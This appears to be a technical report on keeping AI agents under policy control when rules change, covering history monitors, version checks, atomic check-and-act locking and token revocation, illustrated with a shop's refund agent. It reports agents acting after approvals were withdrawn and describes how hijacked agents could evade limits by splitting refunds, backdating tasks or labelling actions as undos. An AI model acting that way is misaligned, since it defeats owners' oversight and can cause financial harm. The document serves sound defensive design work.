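AWS gives the example of a photo-sharing app whose users may view their own photos and any public image. A developer splits the original rule into three: owners may view their photos, anyone may view images, and nobody may view private files. In Cedar, a prohibition overrides any permission, so owners can no longer open their own private photos. The tool reports that the new rules are less permissive than the original. If the developer moves the exception for private files into the rule about images, the tool reports that the new rules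 are equivalent to the original.

*SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) proves that five Cedar analyses are correct, including one that checks whether a second rule set allows everything the first allows. When an analysis finds a problem, it produces a specific request as a counterexample. The proofs assume that the solver works correctly, and they apply to a version of the analyses written in Lean. AWS runs a Rust version and tests it daily against the Lean version on random inputs.

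A Cedar counterexample is one request plus the stored facts the decision depends on, whereas an Agenra witness can be a sequence. One request is enough for a limit on the size of each refund. For a limit on the number of refunds, the application could give Cedar a running count. The analysis would consider every possible count, but not how each refund changes it.

The gateway can also check a rule before accepting it. AWS's *Policy create and update* gives the example of a rule that forbids refunds above 1,000. In strict mode, the gateway examines a new rule together with all existing ones and rejects it if it finds any that are overly permissive, overly restrictive or ineffective. If the customer chooses to ignore such findings, the gateway checks only that the rule fits the declared tools and their inputs.

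AWS also offers a mode that logs decisions without enforcing them, so the owner can see how new rules would treat real requests. She should use a separate copy of the gateway for this, because switching the live one to logging would suspend the old rules too. The log would cover only requests that agents made during the trial.

### Rules that depend on what happened earlier

FORGE, the monitor that Palumbo and colleagues built, enforces rules about an agent's history. It records messages, tool calls and results in a graph, with an arrow from each event to any later event that it may have influenced. One of its rules reads:

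`Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).`

This blocks action *a* if it sends something outside the organisation and depends on both untrusted input and secret data. Other rules pass these labels along the arrows. If the agent reads a secret file, summarises it and tries to email the summary, the email carries the secret label even though the agent didn't attach the file.

A missing arrow can let a leak through, and an unnecessary one can block a harmless email. FORGE's rule language treats any fact it can't derive from the record as false, so the effect of a gap depends on the rule. A rule against emailing after a secret read becomes too lax if the monitor can't find the read, while a rule that requires an earlier approval becomes too strict if the monitor can't find the approval.

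Palumbo and colleagues require the policy to be fixed before the agent starts, so they don't address changes during a run. But FORGE's record would probably help with such a change. It stores events such as file reads, with details like the file's path, so a new rule could apply to reads that happened before the rule existed.

### An invented case: a new rule about unrecorded events

In this invented example, a shop's refund agent starts a session at 09:00. Its monitor checks refund amounts but doesn't record which files the agent reads. At 14:00, the owner adds a rule that forbids the agent from sending email once it has read `fraud.txt`, a secret list of customers under investigation. At 14:05, the agent asks to email a customer.

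Let *h* be 1 if the agent has read the file during this session and 0 otherwise. The new rule blocks email when *h* is 1. The monitor can track reads from 14:00 onwards, but it needs a starting value for *h*. The natural default of 0 is correct for a new session, but if the agent read the file at 10:00, it would let the agent email the contents. Comparing the old and new rules would not reveal this problem, because the rule is correct and the monitor's record is incomplete.

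The owner could assume the worst and set *h* to 1. This takes effect immediately and needs no information about the past, but the agent then can't send email for the rest of the session, even if it never opened the file. For a new daily cap on refunds, the worst case is that the agent has already reached the cap, and for a rule that requires approval, it is that nobody has approved anything. The old rules sometimes make this caution unnecessary. If they had blocked every way of reading `fraud.txt` since 09:00, *h* could safely start at 0.

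She could also rebuild the history from other logs, such as the file server's. A single recorded read proves that *h* is 1. Finding no read proves that *h* is 0 only if the agent could not have altered the logs and they cover every way it could have obtained the contents, including copies of the file and summaries by other agents. The monitor has to start recording reads before the search begins, or it could miss a read during the search.

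After a restart, 0 is the correct starting value only if the agent keeps nothing from the old session. The agent may have saved notes from the file where the new session can read them, and the shop would then have to delete those notes or treat them as secret too. Palumbo and colleagues describe this problem in OpenClaw, a personal agent that serves several people in separate sessions that share one memory.

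A restart can also slow an agent down, because it may need new approvals. In Palumbo and colleagues' test of a system that researches drug side effects, each new session required fresh approval before agents could query a government database. FORGE blocked 40 requests over 15 trials. The research system still reached the correct answer every time, but the average run took 67 seconds instead of 59.

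The shop can combine these options. At 14:00 the monitor sets *h* to 1, which blocks outgoing email while staff search the logs. If complete logs show that the agent didn't read the file, the owner sets *h* to 0. If the logs show that it did, or have gaps, she lets the agent finish its current refunds, deletes its notes and restarts it. Setting *h* back to 0 loosens the constraints, so it should require the same authority as any other loosening. The agent's account of what it read should not count as evidence.

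## FlowReview's version check: actions already under way when the rules change

The rule about `fraud.txt` depended on what the agent had done before the change. A rule can also change after the enforcement kernel has approved an action but before the action takes effect. For example, the kernel approved the $350 refund at 13:59, and the refund was still queued when the limit fell at 14:00.

Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error. A program checks a condition, the condition changes, and the program acts on the earlier result. Agents are prone to it because a long time can pass between approval and action while the agent plans, calls other tools or waits for a person.

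*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories about approvals in the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In 12, the approval had never covered what the agent did. For example, a command ran with arguments that the approval screen had left out. In the other five, something changed after the approval, such as the contents of an approved script. In one OpenClaw advisory, almost identical to the refund problem, an approved action waited in a queue and still ran after the policy had become stricter. Vendors have fixed all 17 faults. Thirteen of the advisories concern OpenClaw, so the collection shows that such faults occur in real products but not how common they are.

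### Cached rules, reread rules and a version check

FlowReview, the control system in *Deny Without Disabling*, governs teams of AI agents that pass information and tasks to one another. The agents propose actions, and a separate program called the commit gate acts as the enforcement kernel by deciding whether to carry them out. *Deny Without Disabling* counts a control as successful only if it blocks the forbidden action and also completes the authorised action that the task needs.

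In their policy-change experiment, teams of two, four or eight agents worked on a task while the policy on one action reversed. In half the runs the policy went from allowing the action to forbidding it, and in the other half from forbidding it to allowing it. The designers compared three ways of handling the change, with 240 runs each:

| Handling of the policy | Forbidden actions carried out | Authorised actions completed |
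|---|---|---|
| Use a cached copy | 120 of 240 | 0 of 120 |
| Reread the current policy | 1 of 240 | 120 of 120 |
| Reread it, then check the version at the gate | 0 of 240 | 83 of 120 |

By design, the cached copy of the old policy gave the wrong answer every time. It allowed actions that the new policy forbade, which accounts for the 120 forbidden actions, and blocked every action that the new policy authorised. The agents' final reports still passed the task check in every run, so a firm that monitored only those reports would have missed the errors.

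Rereading the policy fixed nearly all of this. The designers do not explain the one forbidden action that remained.

The version check removed that action but also blocked 37 authorised ones. The agents had just reread the policy, so outdated rules are an unlikely cause. The gate also checks whether a proposal identifies the right object, operation and destination, and it checks the proposal's lineage, the record of which earlier messages and files it came from. Only 170 of the 240 proposals passed this part of the check, which failed in 29% of all runs. The gate withheld a similar share of the authorised actions, 31%, which suggests the agents had trouble producing the record the gate required rather than understanding the policy.

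A second experiment supports this reading. Agents that reread the policy and faced no gate completed all 120 authorised actions, although only 72% of their proposals had the correct version and lineage. Elsewhere in the same work, an agent correctly reported that the policy allowed an action, then typed an extra full stop in the object's name, and the gate rejected the proposal. This happened only once in 480 cases, so such slips may not explain 37 refusals, and the designers offer no deeper cause.

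The targets, set before the experiment, were to complete at least 90% of authorised actions and to have forbidden actions in no more than 2% of runs. Rereading alone met both, but adding the version check cut completion to 69%.

The difference between one forbidden action and none in 240 runs is too small to show what the check adds or that it is useless. The designers also describe no further rule change between rereading and acting, which is the case a version check is meant to catch. Still, a shop owner would soon switch off a gate that refused three in ten legitimate refunds.

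### Why a second attempt did not help

A gate that rejects an outdated proposal could return it to the agent for correction. The second experiment tested this with four language models in five team line-ups. The paper does not name them, but the neighbouring experiment on permissions used Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-32B and Gemma3-27B.

The gate received a proposal written under the old policy. In one setting, the gate's rejection was final. In another, the agent got a message identifying the mismatch and one chance to write a new proposal. For comparison, other agents wrote their first proposals from the new policy. No setting let a forbidden action through. The agents that started from the new policy completed all 120 authorised actions. Neither the agents that corrected an old proposal nor those that got no second chance completed any.

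By the designers' measure, 79% of the rewritten proposals were valid under the new version, but none had the required link to the current version and its lineage. The designers do not explain why. Since every attempt failed across four models, the fault probably lies in the procedure. For instance, the message may not have contained what an agent needs to rebuild the lineage.

Agents can recover from a refusal when they are free to check the current state again. Santos-Grueiro let models choose their own steps in a ticket system built with LangChain, a toolkit for writing agents, and withdrew or invalidated approvals while actions were pending. After a refusal, the four larger models read the current state before trying again in all 20 runs. They then made 19 authorised changes and no unauthorised ones. Retries also worked in Governable AI's route-planning experiment, but the rules there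 stayed fixed. After a rule change, the safer design is to discard the old proposal and have the agent start again from the current rules.

### Telling the agent that something has changed

An agent might avoid the refusal if it knew about the change. Santos-Grueiro tested this on 18 tasks with five models. The instructions allowed the agent to edit a record only while its approval, and the conditions behind that approval, still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or altered one of those conditions, and the service did not check for this.

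Without a warning, GPT-5.6 Sol completed the task without authority in 25 of 36 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 30. When a notice came with the result of the previous step, those counts fell to 1 and 0. Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, improved only from 26 to 15. In 12 of those 15 runs, it had sent the final change together with the preparatory step, before any notice could reach it.

Giving agents a tool for checking the status was less reliable than sending them a notice, because they had to think to use it. GPT-5.6 Sol checked the status in 34 of 36 runs and acted without authority in only 2, while Sonnet 5.5 checked it in 12 runs and acted without authority in 22.

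So a shop should tell its agents when the rules change. The notice reduces wasted work and lets an agent look for another way to finish. The notice cannot replace the kernel's check, because the rules may change after the agent reads its last message.

### Making the check and the action one step

The kernel has the same difficulty as the agent if it checks first and acts afterwards. Peng (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, gives an example in which no rule changes at all. A team may spend 10 credits a day and has spent 9. Two agents ask at the same moment to transfer 1 credit each, from different accounts:

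| Step | Agent A's payment | Agent B's payment | Team's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Check: 9 + 1 ≤ 10, allowed | | 9 |
| 2 | | Check: 9 + 1 ≤ 10, allowed | 9 |
| 3 | Pay 1 credit | | 10 |
| 4 | | Pay 1 credit | 11 |

Both checks were correct when the kernel made them, and the team still overspent. Adding another check just before each payment doesn't help, because both new checks can also run before either payment is made.

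The system can fix this by making each check and its payment indivisible, as Flask's microkernel did with its own operations. It locks the team's budget, reads the total, pays if the limit allows it, records the new total and releases the lock. Agent B's check waits for the lock. When the check runs, the total is already 10, so the system refuses the payment.

Peng calls the general requirement policy-state serializability. Even when actions overlap, the outcome must match the result of running them one at a time in some order, with each action allowed by the state just before it. Peng's system, MasuGate, locks only the data that a rule reads or an action changes, so payments from unrelated budgets can proceed together. When 256 transfers competed for a budget with room for 50, MasuGate let through exactly 50, while two systems that checked first and paid afterwards let through about 80 on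 average. In a separate test with 16 budgets, where each operation took 10 milliseconds, MasuGate handled 86 operations a second, compared with 53 for a system with one lock for everything.

In these experiments, the amount spent changed but the rules did not. The method extends to the owner's lower refund limit if her change has to take the same lock as the payments. Each payment is then checked and made under the same version of the rules. In the notation used for the refund, *v*(*i*) is the version in force when payment *i* goes through.

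The kernel also has to know what to check at that moment. Santos-Grueiro requires at least one complete justification, made up of these parts:

- an approval that nobody has withdrawn
- the facts on which the approver relied, still unchanged
- any earlier steps that had to finish first
- an exact match between the approved action and the actual one
- continued permission to act by this route, which the owner may have cancelled.

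All the parts the kernel checks must belong to the same approval. Suppose a manager approves a refund based on version 7 of an order record. The record then changes to version 8, and a second manager approves the refund based on that version but later withdraws the approval. A kernel that checked each part separately would find a live approval from the first manager and an up-to-date record from the second, and would pay the refund even though no live approval is based on version 8.

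Santos-Grueiro's system, CommitGate, looks for one complete justification, and the service that makes the change checks it again in the same step as making the change. He compared CommitGate with a recheck just before the action, using 12 authorised and 12 unauthorised cases across three small services. The recheck let through 9 of the unauthorised cases, including every one in which the approval ended after the recheck. CommitGate stopped all 12 unauthorised cases and completed all 12 authorised ones. The cases were scripted, so they demonstrate the mechanism but do not estimate how often it would matter.

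A version check can also be too broad. In one test, all five models grouped two changes that someone had approved for the same version of a ticket. Making the first change raised the version number, so the service refused the second. In another test, a version number that covered a whole service blocked nine harmless actions. All nine went through once each approval listed only the facts it depended on. For the refund agent, a new limit on gift cards should not cancel an approved card refund.

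Santos-Grueiro proved these guarantees with a proof-checking program, but only for a fixed policy. In his model, people can withdraw approvals and facts can change, but the rules about what counts as a justification do not change. The proof would cover a change of rules only if the policy version were one of the facts each approval depends on.

### When no single lock covers both sides

If one service holds the approvals and another holds the money, no single lock covers both. Santos-Grueiro's solution is a reservation, which permits one exact action, works once and soon expires. The approval service checks the justification and issues the reservation, and the payment service uses it up in the same step as the payment.

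If the owner withdraws her approval after that, the reservation stays valid until it expires. If its lifetime is τ and each clock is wrong by at most ε, the payment can happen up to τ + 2ε after the reservation was issued. Short lifetimes are practical. On two cloud machines, 97% of actions on separate records finished within a lifetime of 100 milliseconds, and CommitGate added less than a millisecond on average to a process that took about 50 milliseconds. In his main tests of separate services, he withdrew approvals before issuing any reservation, so the tests don't measure what happens when an approval is withdrawn while a reservation is still valid.

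A bank will not take part in the shop's locks, so the shop can hold back a refund only until it hands the payment over. Peng suggests that the shop first set the money aside and record the intended payment under a unique identifier, so that a retry after a crash cannot pay the customer twice. The shop would then settle the record once it knows the outcome. Peng leaves designing and testing this procedure to later work.

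### Many agents with copies of a permission

Checking every action at one service becomes harder when thousands of agents use dozens of services. Firms therefore often give agents tokens, which are signed permissions that a service can accept without contacting the issuer. Each token is a copy of a decision, and when that decision is revoked, every copy is out of date. In *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, Parakhin (2026) compares these tokens to the copies of shared memory that a computer's processors keep. Chip designers have long had to decide how a processor should detect that its copy is out of date.

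Most tokens expire after a fixed time. If an agent takes *v* actions a second and its token lasts *L* seconds, it can take up to *vL* actions after a revocation. At 100 actions a second, a 60-second token allows up to 6,000. A token can instead expire after *n* uses. The agent must then ask the issuer for a new one, which the issuer refuses if permission has been revoked. A 50-use token allows at most 50 actions after a revocation, however fast the agent works.

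Parakhin simulated both kinds of token and two other methods. With broadcasting, the issuer sends the revocation to every agent. With periodic checks, the agent asks the issuer at intervals whether its permission still stands. The table gives the average number of unauthorised actions in ten runs:

| Method | One fast agent | Chain of payment agents | Agents with sudden bursts |
|---|---|---|---|
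| Broadcasting | 500 | 14.9 | 108.0 |
| Periodic checks | 2,400 | 35.3 | 10.8 |
| Expiry by time | 6,000 | 29.9 | 2,950.8 |
| Expiry by number of uses | 50 | 32.3 | 16.0 |

The results for the fast agent follow from the settings. The agent took 100 actions in every tick, the simulation's unit of time, and all ten runs came out the same. The results confirm the arithmetic but provide little evidence about a working system. The arithmetic also has a flaw, because Parakhin's prediction for periodic checks assumes a network delay of one tick, while the scenario specifies five.

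In the chain of payment agents, where each agent acted only about half the time, expiry by number of uses did no better than expiry by time and varied far more from run to run. The bursts scenario unfairly favours use limits because the timed tokens lasted 3,000 ticks in a 300-tick simulation, so none could expire. Periodic checks did best there because the agents checked often.

A time limit is the weaker control when an agent speeds up, and a use limit is weaker when it slows down. At a steady 100 actions a second, a half-second token and a 50-use token both permit 50 actions and need renewing equally often. If the agent speeds up tenfold, the half-second token permits 500 actions, while the 50-use token still permits 50. An agent that pays ten refunds an hour could keep using a 50-use token for five hours after the owner had revoked it, whereas a 60-second token would probably allow one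 refund at most. A token can carry both limits and expire at whichever comes first, which caps further actions at the smaller of *n* and *vL*.

More frequent renewal takes more time. With a budget of 50 uses, 2% of actions involve contacting the issuer, and with a budget of 10, 10% do. Parakhin calculates that the advantage over broadcasting disappears below about five uses. A budget of one would mean asking the issuer before every action, and even then the permission could lapse between the answer and the action unless both happened in a single step.

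The limit applies to each token separately, so ten agents with 50-use tokens could together take 500 actions after a revocation. It also restricts only the number of actions, regardless of what they do, as Parakhin acknowledges, so a hijacked agent could use its remaining actions for the most harmful ones. Fifty refunds of $500, for example, come to $25,000. A token that expires after $1,000 in payments would be more useful to the shop than one that expires after 50 payments. Whichever quantity the token limits, the kernel has to keep the count, because an agent that kept its own could reset it.

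### Work caught halfway

A refund may be one of several steps. Suppose the agent handles a return by closing the order, cancelling the product's warranty and then paying the customer $350. The owner lowers the limit to $200 after the agent has cancelled the warranty but before it pays. If the kernel applies the new limit when the payment is due, it correctly blocks the refund but leaves the customer with neither the warranty nor the money.

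The shop could let the agent finish under the old rules. The customer was entitled to the refund when the work began, and finishing leaves the shop's records consistent. Agenra's guarantee that a new rule set preserves existing work depends on letting running tasks finish under the old rules.

Finishing is safer if the shop sets the money aside at the start. Peng compared ways of handling payments that wait for a person's approval while other payments draw on the same budget. When the system only rechecked the budget after the approval, competing payments had always used it up, so no approved payment went through. Two other methods let every approved payment go through. One put the budget on hold, so competing payments had to wait for the person's answer. The other reserved only the sum needed and immediately refused any payment that would cut into it. With 64 teams, reservations let 12%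 of unrelated payments through during the one-second wait, compared with 7.5% for holds, so both were slow under heavy load.

A reservation keeps other payments from using the refund money, but it doesn't account for the owner changing her mind. If she lowered the limit because fraudsters were claiming refunds, the reserved $350 is itself a stale permission. When a rule is tightened in response to an attack, the case for stopping unfinished tasks is that some may be the attacker's, and the next step may be irreversible.

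An agent can sometimes continue its task without the forbidden step. Santos-Grueiro asked coding agents to fix a bug and publish the result, then withdrew permission to publish to the live system. The instructions named a separately approved test system as the alternative. The three strongest models published to the test system in 11 of 12 runs and stopped in the other. But the alternative has to be authorised. A refund agent that responded to the $200 limit by paying $200 and then $150 would be evading the rule. It should pass the case to staff instead.

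Undoing the completed steps is attractive when they are reversible. The agent could reopen the order and reinstate the warranty, which would put the customer back where they started without any payment breaking the new limit. But the customer may already have posted the product, and some steps can't be reversed. A person who has read an email can't be made to forget it, and, as Parakhin points out, revoking an agent's access to records does not remove what it has already learned from them. Reversing a step is also an action that needs permission, which the new rules may have withdrawn. The kernel can't exempt every action an agent describes as an undo, because a hijacked agent would then describe its actions that way.

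Some designs prepare for this. Peng describes CoAgent, which coordinates agents through tools whose effects it can undo, and Cordon, which tries out effects on a separate copy of the data and holds back outgoing messages until it has validated them. The shop could get some of the same benefit by having the agent cancel the warranty only after the payment has gone through. A blocked refund would then leave much less to repair.

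The right choice depends on why the owner changed the limit, which the kernel cannot infer from the new number, so she has to state it as part of the change. If she is only trying to save money, the new rule set could let returns that began before 14:00 finish under the $500 limit until 18:00, up to a total of $2,000. If she suspects fraud, it could stop them all and send them to staff. The kernel must take the starting times from its own log, because an agent could otherwise backdate a return to keep paying under the old limit.

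Such a grace period permits nothing that the old rules forbade, so the change as a whole still tightens the rules. A shift supervisor who may only tighten the rules could therefore make it alone. Changing the deadline later that day, from 18:00 to midnight, would loosen the rules and need the second signature.
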